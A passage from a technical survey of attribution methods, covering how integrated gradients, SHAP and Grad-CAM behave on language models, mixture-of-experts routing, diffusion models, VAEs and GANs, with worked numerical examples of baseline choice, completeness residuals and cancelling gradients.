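Integrated gradients did badly on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 1B, but it beat Semantic Scope in five of the twelve settings, including all four with Qwen models. On Gemma 3 4B's translations, it beat every other method. The early-token problem therefore doesn't make the ranking unreliable in every model. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma's alternating local and global attention may affect the methods differently, but they didn't test this.

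The result on Gemma 3 4B also depended on the method of removing tokens. With padding embeddings instead of zero vectors, integrated gradients scored 0.42 and Temperature Scope 0.48. On Llama and Qwen, the Jacobian Scopes kept their advantage with either replacement.

### Why integrated gradients did better in GrAInS

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, came to a more favourable view of integrated gradients. (The first author is Duy Nguyen, not the Giang Nguyen who proposed the Attribution Contract.) Their method, GrAInS, uses attributions to steer a model towards better answers. The target score compares a preferred answer with a rejected one:

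$$f(x)=\log p(y_{\text{pos}}\mid x)-\log p(y_{\text{neg}}\mid x).$$

For text tasks, GrAInS selects the three tokens that most favour each answer and replaces each group of three with a baseline. It records how the model's activations change, then combines the changes from 50 examples into one steering direction per layer. GrAInS adds these directions to the model's activations while the model answers new questions.

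Nguyen and colleagues compared ways of choosing the tokens on Llama 3.1 8B, using three multiple-choice tests of truthfulness, toxicity and reliance on the given context. Average accuracy was 50.1 per cent without steering, 52.8 with random tokens, 55.4 with plain gradients, 58.2 with SmoothGrad and 59.8 with integrated gradients. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of the input, scored slightly higher than integrated gradients on the context test, with 71.1 per cent against 70.9.

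They conclude that integrated gradients is the most reliable of the three methods for both language and vision-language models. But the comparison covers only one language model, and they give no margins of error. Steering with randomly chosen tokens also produced more than a quarter of the improvement, so accuracy after steering is only an indirect measure of attribution quality.

Liu and colleagues removed the top-ranked tokens from each prompt and measured the effect on that prompt's prediction. GrAInS pools 50 prompts before any testing, so errors in individual attributions can average out. Some early tokens may also be useful for steering. The truthfulness prompts begin with instructions to answer literally and avoid common myths, so a bias towards the start of the prompt could favour words from those instructions.

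The two versions of integrated gradients also differ in their number of steps. GrAInS uses only five on Llama. Its formula spaces them evenly, so the first gradient is taken a fifth of the way along the path, which skips the region closest to the baseline. Liu and colleagues used 20 points in their benchmark, starting a twentieth of the way along. The cruder approximation may therefore have given GrAInS a better ranking because it left out the least realistic inputs.

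GrAInS also sums the signed attributions of a token's coordinates, while Liu and colleagues take the length of the attribution vector. If two coordinates contribute +5 and −5, the sum is 0 and the length is about 7.1. Large gradients that only change the direction of a token's vector can cancel in the sum but not in the length. Subtracting one answer's log-probability from the other's also removes any effect a token has equally on both, which may include some of the attention sink's influence.

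Either difference could have favoured integrated gradients in GrAInS, and nobody has separated their effects. The description of the baseline as a "zero or masked token embedding" also leaves unclear which of the two was used. The results are compatible because integrated gradients can find tokens that are useful for steering and still give a misleading map of a single prediction.

### Jumps between experts

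Integrated gradients has an additional problem in mixture-of-experts models. Some layers of these models contain many sub-networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts, keeps the top few and combines their outputs using weights based on the scores. The weights change smoothly with the input, but a tiny change in the input can replace one of the selected experts with another, which makes the output jump.

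Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the whole change in the score, but the gradients along the path miss any jump in it. Let $\alpha$ run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Suppose the score is $\alpha$ on the first half of the path and $\alpha+2$ on the second half, where the model uses a different expert. The score rises from 0 to 3, but its gradient is 1 on both sides of the switch, so the attributions sum to 1 instead of 3, no matter how many steps are used.

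If the analyst uses the second expert for the whole path, the score is $\alpha+2$, which rises from 2 to 3, so an attribution of 1 satisfies completeness. But this attribution explains a model that can't switch experts. It leaves out any influence a word had by sending a token to a different expert, even if that was the main reason the word mattered.

Nguyen tested both versions on OLMoE with 60 questions and a zero baseline. The frozen version kept the experts selected for the real input and let only their weights change. The measure was the residual, the gap between the summed attributions and the actual change in the logit, as a share of that change:

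$$R=\frac{\sum_t\bigl|\sum_iA_i^{(t)}-(f_t(x)-f_t(x'))\bigr|}{\sum_t\bigl|f_t(x)-f_t(x')\bigr|}.$$

The outer sums run over the generated tokens, and $A_i^{(t)}$ is the attribution of input token $i$ for generated token $t$. When the router chose experts separately at every point, the median residual was 56 per cent at 20 steps, 121 per cent at 50 and 47 per cent at 200. With frozen routing, the median was 37 per cent at 50 steps and 17 per cent at 200. Frozen routing gave the lower residual on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 at 200.

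A residual can rise with more steps if the path has a short, steep stretch. Suppose the score climbs by 1 between 0.616 and 0.626, with a slope of 100. Twenty evenly spaced points miss the stretch and give an estimated rise of 0. With 50 points, one falls inside and contributes 100/50 = 2, twice the true rise. With 200 points, two fall inside and give the correct total of 1. The usual advice to add steps until the sums match can therefore increase the residual before reducing it, and if the score jumps, the sums may never match.

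Nguyen's code was accurate to within 0.001 per cent on a linear model, so a simple programming error is unlikely to explain the residuals. Freezing the routing didn't bring the residual to zero, so expert selection isn't the only source. In pilot runs on Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, the residuals were large and unstable when routing was recomputed. Freezing the routing changed them substantially, but they didn't settle at a low value with either method. When the residual is large, the scores can't serve as shares of the change in the logit, though their ranking may still be useful.

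### Masks that the model has trained on

Masked-diffusion language models have a more natural baseline, the mask token, because it already stands for a missing word. During training, each token becomes a mask with probability $t$, which varies between 0 and 1, so the model learns to predict missing words from texts with a few, many or all of their tokens masked.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define a token's attribution in Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model, as the drop in the output logit when a mask replaces the token. They argue that the result is meaningful only if the model has trained on inputs with missing tokens, and that zero vectors and random tokens are off-distribution as replacements.

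The argument strongly supports replacing whole tokens but only partly supports integrated gradients. Masked prompts are in-distribution for the model, but vectors halfway between the mask and a word are not. Madsen and colleagues' own definition avoids this problem because it compares two complete inputs and needs no path between them.

Nguyen measured the residual of integrated gradients on two versions of Steerling-8B. On the base model, the residual fell from 97 per cent with one step to 47 per cent with 32, 26 per cent with 128 and 18 per cent with 256. On the version trained to follow instructions, it fell from 128 per cent with one step to 13 per cent with 2,048, with small rises along the way. The stated setup uses a zero baseline, so these figures don't test the advantage of a mask-token baseline.

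Nguyen attributes the steadier decline to how diffusion models generate text. Steerling's unmasking order is fixed once generation ends, and the attribution replays that order, whereas OLMoE's router can select different experts at every point on the path. Because the two models also differ in architecture, size and training data, Nguyen compares only the shapes of the curves. The values on the curves are similar, with 18 per cent for the Steerling base model at 256 steps and 17 per cent for OLMoE with frozen routing at 200 steps.

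Both papers come from Guide Labs, which develops Steerling, and Nguyen is an author of both. An autoregressive model without experts would be a useful control because it has no router to cause jumps. If its residual also fell steadily with more steps, the advantage would come from not having expert routing rather than from diffusion.

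## Latent variables in VAEs, GANs and latent diffusion

A VAE or GAN accepts any latent vector of the right length, so every point on the integrated gradients path is a valid input, which is not true for text. The analyst still needs a target score. For example, if $G$ is the decoder or generator and $s$ is a classifier that rates how much a face is smiling, the score is $f(z)=s(G(z))$, and an attribution divides the smile rating among the coordinates of $z$.

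### Why zero is an average, not an absence

The all-zero vector is the centre of a VAE's latent distribution. In a model of faces, it would probably give a fairly average face with some degree of smile. Suppose that face scores 0.4 for smiling and the face under study scores 0.9. With the all-zero vector as the baseline, the attributions sum to 0.5. They explain why this face smiles more than the average one, but not why the average one scores 0.4.

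The centre of a latent space can also correspond to an image with particular features. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, which first passes a random vector $z$ of 512 numbers through a small mapping network to get a second vector, $w$. The mean of all the $w$ vectors gives an average face. *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (2020) reports that as $w$ moves towards that mean, the faces turn to the front, the lighting becomes flat, facial hair becomes rarer and the skin becomes lighter. An attribution that uses this mean as its baseline therefore treats these features as neutral.

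The path to zero has a problem of its own when there are many coordinates. If $z$ has 512 independent coordinates, each with variance 1, the expected value of its squared length is 512, so a typical length is

$$\|z\|\approx\sqrt{512}\approx 22.6.$$

The length has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so nearly all samples fall between 20.5 and 24.8. The midpoint of the path from zero has length 11.3, and the chance of drawing a vector that short is less than one in $10^{70}$. Of 20 evenly spaced points on the path, only the last two have lengths in the usual range. Almost no samples land near zero because that region has so little volume, even though the probability density is highest there. With two coordinates, 22 per cent of samples are shorter than half the typical length of $\sqrt2$, so zero is not an unusual starting point.

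Unusually short vectors can still give clean pictures. In StyleGAN, moving $w$ towards its mean removes nearly all visible artefacts. The gradients on the path may therefore come from clean pictures, but ones much more average than the model's usual output.

### Other baselines

| Baseline | What the model generates from it | Length halfway along a straight path | What the attribution explains |
|---|---|---|---|
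| Zero vector | a fairly average image | 11.3 | the difference from the centre |
| Mean of StyleGAN's $w$ vectors | an average face | no fixed value | the difference from the average face |
| Random draw | an arbitrary image | about 16.0 | the difference from that image |
| Encoded reference | a chosen image | depends on the reference | the difference from the chosen image |

The mean of a VAE's prior is the zero vector. StyleGAN's mapping network is nonlinear, so it doesn't map the zero vector to its mean output. For example, squaring a standard normal variable maps zero to zero, but the average output is 1.

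Random draws work better as baselines for latent vectors than for photographs. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) notes that a picture of uniform random noise is an outlier, whereas a random latent vector is what the generator was built to receive. The paper also points out that a zero baseline gives dark pixels almost no attribution. With that baseline, a latent coordinate of 0.01 likewise gets almost none, however strongly the generator responds to it. A single random draw is an arbitrary comparison, so the analyst should average the attributions over many draws.

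A straight line between two draws still passes through short vectors, but a curved path avoids them:

$$z(\theta)=\cos(\theta)\,z'+\sin(\theta)\,z,\qquad 0\le\theta\le 90^\circ.$$

Halfway along, the vector is $0.71z'+0.71z$, whose length is again about 22.6. If $z'$ and $z$ are independent draws, every point on the curve follows the same distribution as they do. The curve needs no extra computation and preserves completeness.

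An encoded reference suits a more specific question, such as why a person looks happier in one photograph than in another. A VAE's encoder can supply the reference vector. With a basic GAN, the analyst has to search for a vector that reproduces the reference photograph, and the reproduction may be imperfect.

### Generators that ignore the length of the vector

Some generators divide $z$ by its length before using it, and StyleGAN's public code does so by default. Doubling $z$ then leaves the image unchanged, provided the analyst fixes the noise that StyleGAN adds at each layer. An analyst can double $z$ in any generator to check quickly whether the length of $z$ affects the image.

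For such a model, $f(cz)=f(z)$ for every positive $c$. Differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ gives $\sum_i z_i\,\partial f/\partial z_i=0$. Differentiating with respect to $z$ instead shows that the gradient at $\alpha z$ is the gradient at $z$ divided by $\alpha$. Integrated gradients from zero then becomes

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=z_i\,\frac{\partial f(z)}{\partial z_i}\int_0^1\frac{d\alpha}{\alpha},$$

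and this integral is infinite. The whole path shows one and the same picture, so there is no gradual change for the method to divide up.

Integrated gradients will still return numbers when a computer runs it. For $f(z)=z_1/\|z\|$ at $z=(3,4)$, the output is 0.6 and the gradient is (0.128, −0.096), so gradient times input gives 0.384 and −0.384. Integrated gradients returns 1.38 and −1.38 with 20 points on the path, and 2.41 and −2.41 with 300 points. The attributions grow without limit as the analyst adds points, while their sum stays at zero instead of approaching 0.6. Their ranking never changes, because it is the same as the ranking of gradient times input at the real vector.

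Many implementations add a tiny constant to the vector's length to avoid dividing by zero. The integral is then finite, but almost all of the change in the score happens in a short stretch next to zero, which evenly spaced points skip. Starting from a random draw fixes the problem, because the division projects the straight line onto the sphere where ordinary vectors lie. Another option is to attribute the score to $w$, which comes after the division.

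### Paths that follow the data

Even a path of ordinary latent vectors can produce unexpected images. Karras and colleagues note that features absent from both endpoints may appear in the middle of a straight latent path. If neither endpoint face wears glasses but the halfway face does, some of the gradients along the path are computed on faces with glasses.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, choose a path along which the decoded picture changes as little as possible from point to point. They start with a straight line of latent vectors $z_0,\dots,z_T$, spaced $\delta t$ apart, and adjust the interior ones to minimize

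$$E=\frac12\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\frac{1}{\delta t}\,\|G(z_{i+1})-G(z_i)\|^2.$$

Suppose the decoder squares a single number and the path runs from 0 to 1 through one interior point. If that point is 0.5, the decoded values are 0, 0.25 and 1, so the second jump is three times as large as the first. Moving the point to 0.71 makes both jumps about 0.5 and lowers the sum of their squares from 0.625 to about 0.5. With more coordinates, minimizing this sum changes the path's route as well as the spacing of its points.

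Zaher and colleagues used such paths to explain image classifiers, with a VAE generating the intermediate images. On photographs of pets and flowers, they compared the resulting attributions with those from three other versions of integrated gradients, using sensitivity and infidelity, both of which are better when lower. Sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution map after a small change to the photograph. Infidelity is the squared error when the attributions are used to predict how the classifier's score will change.

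| Method | Sensitivity, pets | Infidelity, pets | Sensitivity, flowers | Infidelity, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 7.65 | 0.74 | 15.26 |
| Blurred path | 0.75 | 6.41 | 0.67 | 12.19 |
| Average over noisy copies | 0.42 | 4.30 | 0.38 | 9.81 |
| Manifold path | 0.17 | 1.86 | 0.21 | 3.46 |

The manifold path performs much better, but much of the improvement may come from the VAE. Zaher and colleagues trained the classifiers on the VAE's reconstructions, which favours a path made of such images. The VAE also smooths out small disturbances, which would lower the sensitivity on any path through it. Comparing the curved path with a straight one in latent space would separate these effects from the benefit of the curve, but they made this comparison only visually. In one of their examples, the two paths produced similar maps.

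They also tested photographs altered to make their integrated gradients maps resemble another picture's map. With a VGG-16 classifier on pets, the maps before and after the alteration had a similarity of 0.43 for integrated gradients and 0.87 for the manifold path. The attack targeted the straight path, so one designed for the manifold path could change its maps more.

The method requires training the VAE for 150 passes through the dataset, then adjusting each path up to 300 times. With 20 interior points, that would take up to 6,000 decoder evaluations with gradients, plus those needed to choose the size of each adjustment. The VAE also couldn't reproduce a plain black picture, so Zaher and colleagues had to add black and white pictures to its training data to get the usual baselines. An analyst explaining an existing VAE already has a decoder, so they could skip the training but would still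 need to search for each path.

Interpolating between two latent vectors takes less computation than searching for the best curve. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes Latent Integrated Gradients, in which a GAN edits an image until the classifier's score is near zero and then generates the pictures in between. Its formula takes the gradients at these pictures but multiplies each by the straight-line difference between the endpoints, so completeness can fail. For $f=x_1x_2$ on the curved path $(t,t^2)$ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the attributions sum to 5/6, although the function rises by 1. Multiplying each gradient by the actual movement along the curve gives 1.

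*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) also objects that every image on the path is synthetic, so the original image never enters the calculation. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (2021) remedies both problems by tracking how each pixel changes along the decoded path, then adding a short straight segment from the reconstruction to the original image.

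*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* needs no generative model, because its method measures distance by how much the explained model's output changes. This avoids regions where the output changes steeply, but does not constrain the intermediate images to be realistic.

Changing the path doesn't reliably help either. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* ranked 11 methods on ImageNet photographs using six measures, two of which gave identical values. Guided integrated gradients, which moves first along features with small gradients, had a better average rank than the ordinary version on a vision transformer (4.33 against 5.17), but a worse one on ResNet-50 (6.33 against 5.67) and on CLIP's image encoder (7.83 against 5.17). The blurred path ranked worse than the ordinary version on all three models. The benchmark didn't include generators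 or manifold paths.

### Coordinates without a fixed meaning

Even with a good baseline and path, it may be unclear what the scores refer to. A single coordinate of a latent vector may not correspond to anything in particular, whereas a pixel has a place in the picture and a token is a piece of text.

Suppose the score is $f(z)=w\cdot z$ with weights $w=(1,0)$, and the latent vector is $z=(1,1)$. With a zero baseline, the attribution is (1, 0), so the first coordinate gets everything. Now rotate the latent space by 45 degrees and build the reverse rotation into the generator:

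$$z'=(0,\sqrt2),\qquad w'=\left(\tfrac1{\sqrt2},\tfrac1{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \text{attribution}=(0,1).$$

The image and the score are the same as before, but the second coordinate now gets all the attribution. No one can tell from the generated images which version is in use. A bell curve with equal spread in all directions stays the same under any rotation, so both versions generate the same images equally often.

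More generally, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that any two or more independent latent variables can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that every new variable depends on every old one while the overall distribution stays the same. Unlabelled images alone therefore aren't enough to identify the version in which each coordinate controls one property, such as pose or hair colour. Some coordinates may still be meaningful, because a model's design or training can favour certain axes. The analyst has to check this by changing one coordinate at a time and looking at the resulting images.

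StyleGAN's second vector, $w$, is a partial remedy. If the training photographs include no long-haired men, the mapping from $z$ to images has to curve so that no $z$ produces one. $w$ doesn't have to follow a fixed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of this curvature. Karras and colleagues found that $w$ separates properties better than $z$, but this doesn't guarantee that each property has its own coordinate.

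Labels give a firmer solution. *InterFaceGAN* (2020) finds a boundary in latent space between faces with and without a given attribute. The direction perpendicular to the boundary represents that attribute, and the analyst can compute attributions for directions instead of coordinates. In the example, the direction that matters is (1, 0), and the component of (1, 1) along it is 1. After the rotation, the direction is (0.71, 0.71), and the component of (0, 1.41) along it is still 1.

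### Resampling latent variables with SHAP and LIME

SHAP and LIME are just as sensitive to rotation. For the linear score above, both give (1, 0) before the rotation and (0, 1) after it. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that a related method, SAGE, has a weaker kind of stability. SAGE measures how much each feature improves a model's predictions across a dataset, and its values stay the same if the analyst replaces gene counts with their logarithms. The guarantee covers reversible changes to one feature at a time, but not rotations, which mix features.

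SHAP, however, handles missing features better here than it does on text or photographs. Like Lundberg and Lee, Covert and colleagues average the model's output over the missing features, given the ones that remain. The coordinates of a GAN's $z$ are independent, so averaging over new random draws for the missing ones gives the right result. Setting half of 512 coordinates to zero shortens the vector to about 16, but resampling them keeps its length near 22.6, so each altered vector is an ordinary input. LIME can use the same replacements.

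This advantage depends on the coordinates being independent. A VAE's encoded photographs may not follow the bell curve closely, so a mixture of encoded and random coordinates can still be unusual. StyleGAN's $w$ coordinates can depend on each other, so resampling only one may give a combination that the mapping network never produces.

Replacing coordinates at random also requires averaging over several draws. A GAN needs only one network pass per image, so 500 coalitions with 20 draws each take 10,000 passes. With 512 separate players, 500 coalitions are few, so the individual scores will be noisy.

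Grouping the layers helps with this. StyleGAN uses $w$ separately at every layer, and Karras and colleagues generated faces using one vector for some layers and another for the rest. The coarse layers controlled pose, face shape and glasses, the middle ones smaller facial features, and the fine ones mainly colour. With these three groups as players, exact Shapley values would require only eight coalitions. Rotating the coordinates wouldn't change the scores, because each group would still control the same layers.

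StyleGAN's training makes such mixtures more realistic. Karras and colleagues built 90 per cent of the images in one training run from two vectors, then measured image quality with FID, where lower is better. Images mixed from two vectors scored 5.11, compared with 8.22 for a network trained without mixing. Mixing four vectors still reduced quality, with scores of 9.03 and 17.41 respectively. They used mixing to study the generator rather than to compute attributions.

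### Gradients through the denoising chain

A diffusion model's initial noise can be treated as its latent vector. For a 512 × 512 image, Stable Diffusion starts from a vector of 16,384 random numbers, whose length is typically 128. Halfway to a zero baseline, the noise has a quarter of its normal variance, which the network wasn't trained on at the first denoising step. The curved path between two random draws avoids this problem. The noise values form a grid, so each has a position in the image, unlike the coordinates of a GAN's latent vector. But every denoising step mixes information across the grid, so noise in one corner can affect an object elsewhere.

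To attribute the finished image to the noise or the prompt, the analyst needs gradients through every step. Let step $t$ compute $x_{t-1}=h_t(x_t,e)$, where $e$ is the encoded prompt, and let $J_t$ be the matrix of derivatives of $h_t$ with respect to $x_t$. If $F$ is the score of the final latent image $x_0$, then

$$\frac{dF}{dx_T}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_0}J_1J_2\cdots J_T,\qquad
\frac{dF}{de}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_0}J_1\cdots J_{t-1}\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial e}.$$

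The gradient with respect to the prompt has one term per denoising step because the network receives the prompt at every step. The term for an early step contains a long product of matrices, which can make the gradient unstable. Over 50 steps, a small change that grows by 10 per cent per step becomes 117 times as large, while one that shrinks by 10 per cent per step falls to about half a per cent of its original size. A few directions can therefore dominate the attribution while others contribute almost nothing.

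Memory is the other difficulty. Computing a gradient normally requires storing the intermediate results of every step, so if one step takes 10 gigabytes, 50 steps take 500. The usual workaround is to store only the latent image between steps and recompute the rest when needed, which keeps memory close to that of one step but adds a second forward pass.

With 25 points on the path, 50 denoising steps and 2 passes per step, integrated gradients takes 2,500 forward passes, 2,500 more for recomputation and 2,500 backward passes. This is still much less computation than the 50,000 forward passes that SHAP needs for 500 coalitions with one seed. Computing the gradient at each step separately, with the incoming latent image held fixed, takes even less, but it omits the prompt's effects at earlier steps, including most of the layout.

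### The empty prompt and DiffuSAGE

For many diffusion models, an empty prompt is a better text baseline than a zero vector. Classifier-free guidance requires a prediction without the prompt, so the network has to train on some examples without text. Yadeta notes that about 10 per cent of Stable Diffusion v1.5's training steps dropped the text. The empty prompt is therefore an ordinary input for this model.

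Integrated gradients can run from the encoded empty prompt to the encoded real prompt, with the seed fixed. The attributions then sum to the difference in score between the two finished images. The empty prompt still produces a picture, so this baseline represents a missing instruction rather than a missing image. The points between the two prompts are still mixtures that the network never trained on, as with mask tokens in text. An attribution to one word can also include the effects of other words, because the text encoder has already combined them.

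DiffuSAGE, from Yadeta's master's thesis, was designed for this task. It scores a generated image by its CLIP similarity to the prompt and combines integrated gradients with Aumann-Shapley values, a continuous version of Shapley values. With a zero baseline, the two formulas are identical. The baseline can also be a null token. The listed settings are 25 interpolation points and 100 denoising steps.

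The algorithm printed in the thesis is simpler. At each denoising step, it takes the plain gradient of the score with respect to each word's embedding, multiplies it by a weight for that step and adds up the results. It doesn't follow a path from a baseline or multiply by the distance travelled. Yadeta rescales the final scores to sum to 1 and says this satisfies the Shapley sum property, but almost any set of numbers can be rescaled to sum to 1. Completeness requires that if the prompt raises the CLIP similarity by 0.12, the attributions sum to 0.12 without rescaling.

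The prompt affects the target score in two ways. Changing "Mars" alters both the picture and the text CLIP compares it with. To measure only the effect on the picture, the analyst has to keep the comparison text fixed.

DiffuSAGE scores 0.820 on insertion (higher is better), compared with 0.730 for DF-RISE and 0.693 for DF-CAM. On deletion (lower is better), it scores 0.550, compared with 0.615 for DF-RISE and 0.604 for DF-CAM. These tests add and remove prompt words, but DF-RISE and DF-CAM score image regions, so the comparison depends on how their maps were converted into word rankings. The results table has no margins of error.

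In a survey of 51 people, 80 per cent correctly matched DiffuSAGE's heat map for "astronaut" to the word, as did 94 per cent for "horse" and 76 per cent for "Mars". They agreed less with its word scores. For "a man drinking coffee", DiffuSAGE ranked "coffee" first, but only 11 people did, while 21 chose "man" and 19 chose "drinking". Yadeta thinks this shows that the method reveals priorities people overlook, but the scores could equally be wrong, and the survey can't show which. Yadeta also left out some high-resolution images because the computation needed too much GPU memory.

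## Grad-CAM on decoders, denoisers and transformers

Grad-CAM produces a heat map over an image, so it can't attribute a score to a latent vector with no spatial layout. Integrated gradients can, because it works on any vector the model receives. Grad-CAM needs a class score or a substitute, a late layer whose grid still lines up with the image, and channels whose effect on the score remains detectable after spatial averaging.

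The last condition holds exactly in one kind of network. Class activation mapping (CAM), the older method that Grad-CAM generalizes, applies to classifiers that average each channel over all $Z$ positions and feed the averages into a linear layer:

$$y^c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}+b^c.$$

The gradient of the score is $w_k^c/Z$ at every position of channel $k$, so averaging it loses no information. Even here, it is less certain that positions in the activation grid match positions in the image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls assuming this a "huge leap of trust", though a reasonable one for convolutional networks, where each activation depends on a limited patch of the image.

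### When opposite gradients cancel

Most networks do more than average the activations after the chosen layer. Suppose a channel detects a ball on a grid with two cells, and the target score $y$ is the logit for the answer "left". A ball in the left cell raises this logit and a ball in the right cell lowers it. If $y=A_1-A_2$, where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the channel's activations in the left and right cells, the gradients are +1 and −1. With activations of 2 and 1, the left cell contributes +2 and the right cell −1. But the average gradient is 0, so Grad-CAM gives the channel no weight and the map is blank.

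Gradients that only partly cancel can produce a map that is worse than a blank one. If the second gradient is −0.8, the average is 0.1 and the map shows 0.2 on the left and 0.1 on the right. The map marks the right-hand cell as evidence for "left", although that cell lowered the score by 0.8.

Two variants of Grad-CAM treat this case differently. LayerCAM keeps a separate gradient for each cell and drops the negative ones, so its map shows 2 and 0 for the two cells. Grad-CAM++ weights the channel by a weighted sum of only the positive gradients. This weight is positive but applies to both cells, so the map still highlights the wrong one.

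### The encoder of a VAE and the critic of a GAN

A VAE's encoder is close to the kind of network Grad-CAM was designed for. It takes a photograph, usually processes it with convolutional layers, and outputs a mean for each latent variable. In 2020, Wenqian Liu and colleagues used one of these means, $\mu_m$, in place of the class score, so the map shows which parts of the photograph push that mean upwards. However, the sign of a latent variable is arbitrary. If $\mu_m=-2$, the ReLU removes the features that made the mean unusually low, and the analyst has to target $-\mu_m$ to see them. Rotated latent spaces are also a problem here, because the map can show which parts of the photograph raise coordinate 7 even if coordinate 7 has no particular meaning.

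A decoder turns a vector into an image, so there is no input image to highlight. An analyst can still score the output with another model, such as a smile classifier, and compute a heatmap over one of the decoder's intermediate feature maps. That heatmap relates the smile to an intermediate stage of image generation, not to the latent variables that caused it. The usual choice of layer, the last convolutional one, also fails because in a decoder it has the least high-level content. A classifier's feature maps get coarser and richer in content towards the end, whereas a decoder's start coarse and end near the pixels.

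A GAN's generator has the same problem. The discriminator takes an image and returns one score, so Grad-CAM works on it without changes. If the generator produces a hand with six fingers, the map may highlight the hand, but this explains the discriminator's score, not why the generator produced the extra finger. In theory, if the generator matches the data perfectly, the best possible discriminator returns 0.5 for every image, so its gradients are zero and the map highlights nothing.

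Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Visual Artifacts in Diffusion Models via Explainable AI-based Flaw Activation Maps*, trained a separate VGG16 classifier to tell real photographs from a diffusion model's images, then used Grad-CAM on the "fake" class to find suspicious regions. They averaged these maps over a batch and, in training, added more noise and strengthened attention where the average was high. FID (lower is better) fell from 27.0 to 19.7 on pictures of flowers and from 9.4 to 9.1 on churches.

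These gains suggest that the maps contain information useful for training, but they don't show that a map locates the flaw in a given picture, because averaging over a batch leaves only the parts of the frame where the classifier tends to find flaws.

### DF-CAM and the sum of the predicted noise

An image denoiser has many feature maps but no class score to serve as Grad-CAM's target. Park and colleagues designed DF-CAM for the U-Net, a convolutional network that predicts the noise in many diffusion models. DF-CAM uses the sum of all the values in the U-Net's output at a given step as the target score.

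The sum is a single number that can be differentiated, but it has little connection to what the picture shows. If a channel helps draw an edge by raising the prediction by 1 on one side and lowering it by 1 on the other, the sum stays the same and the channel gets no weight. Shapes consist largely of such contrasts, while the sum reflects the overall level of the prediction. The cancellation from the two-cell example can therefore happen twice, once across the output and once across the feature map.

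The target doesn't include the prompt either, but Park and colleagues still interpret the maps in terms of the prompt's words. For "an astronaut riding a horse", the early maps highlighted the horse's head and tail, and Park and colleagues attribute later activity around the saddle to the word "riding". To support this, they compared the maps with relevance scores between each word and the image. Between steps 2 and 4, the score for "astronaut" fell, the score for "horse" rose, and the highlighted area moved from the rider to the horse. But they picked these steps because the scores changed there, so the example doesn't show how often the maps and scores agree.

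In the deletion and insertion tests, a good map has a high deletion score and a low insertion score. DF-CAM scored 0.701 on deletion, which was worse than DF-RISE and only slightly better than random. It scored 0.553 on insertion, the best of the methods tested. The tests have the weakness already noted for DF-RISE.

DF-CAM takes much less compute than DF-RISE because it needs no masked runs, but choosing among its maps is difficult. A 30-step generation gives 30 maps for every layer. A U-Net shrinks its grid and then enlarges it again, so its coarsest layers are in the middle. A map from the middle and one from near the output can highlight different regions, and Grad-CAM's usual rule of using the last layer doesn't settle which to use.

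A target tied to a named concept would be easier to interpret. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, built a system that takes a denoiser's activations and answers questions about them in words. It could use activations from early denoising steps to describe what the final image would contain. They also used it to find which parts of the denoiser, rather than which regions of the image, contribute to an attribute named in a question.

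### Image tokens inside a language model

A vision-language model that writes text has a natural target score, the logit of a generated token. It also has something like a feature map, because the vectors at the image-token positions can be arranged back into a grid. But each vector may describe more than its own patch, because the image encoder mixes information between patches and the language model mixes it further. A vector at the position of a fork can carry information about the plate beside it. Timothée Darcet and colleagues found in 2023 that vision transformers also reuse some uninformative background patches to store information about the whole image, which can produce a bright spot in the heatmap over an empty sky.

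Shen (2025) notes in *GLIMPSE* that gradients in deep multimodal transformers often vanish or oscillate between layers, which leaves Grad-CAM's maps fragmented.

LLaVA-CAM applies Smooth Grad-CAM++, a Grad-CAM variant, to LLaVA and treats each generated token as a separate output. Smooth Grad-CAM++ averages gradients over noisy copies of the input to make them more stable. It otherwise works like Grad-CAM++, so it can still highlight a cell that lowered the score.

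The best layer for such a map comes before the last one. In the last layer of a language model, a token's logit depends only on the vector at one text position, so the gradient at every image position is zero. In *Diffusion-CAM*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-CAM at four layers of LaViDa, a vision-language model that generates text by masked diffusion. They compared the map's brightness on labelled objects with its brightness on the background. The ratio was 2.18 at layer 10, 1.44 at layer 20, 1.19 at layer 25 and 1.00 at layer 29.

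### Token Activation Maps

Explaining one token at a time raises another problem, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, illustrate with a caption that mentions a plate and then a fork. The map for "fork" also lights up on the plate. Their method, TAM, starts with the map

$$A_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(F^v w_i),$$

where $F^v$ holds the model's output vectors at the image positions and $w_i$ is the weight vector that the model uses to compute the logit of token $i$. The map therefore shows how strongly each image position would itself predict "fork".

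TAM then averages the maps of the prompt words and earlier answer words, weighted by how related each one is to "fork", and subtracts the result $E_i$. Least squares sets the scale:

$$s=\arg\min_s\sum_j\bigl(A_{j,i}-sE_{j,i}\bigr)^2=\frac{\sum_jA_{j,i}E_{j,i}}{\sum_jE_{j,i}^2}.$$

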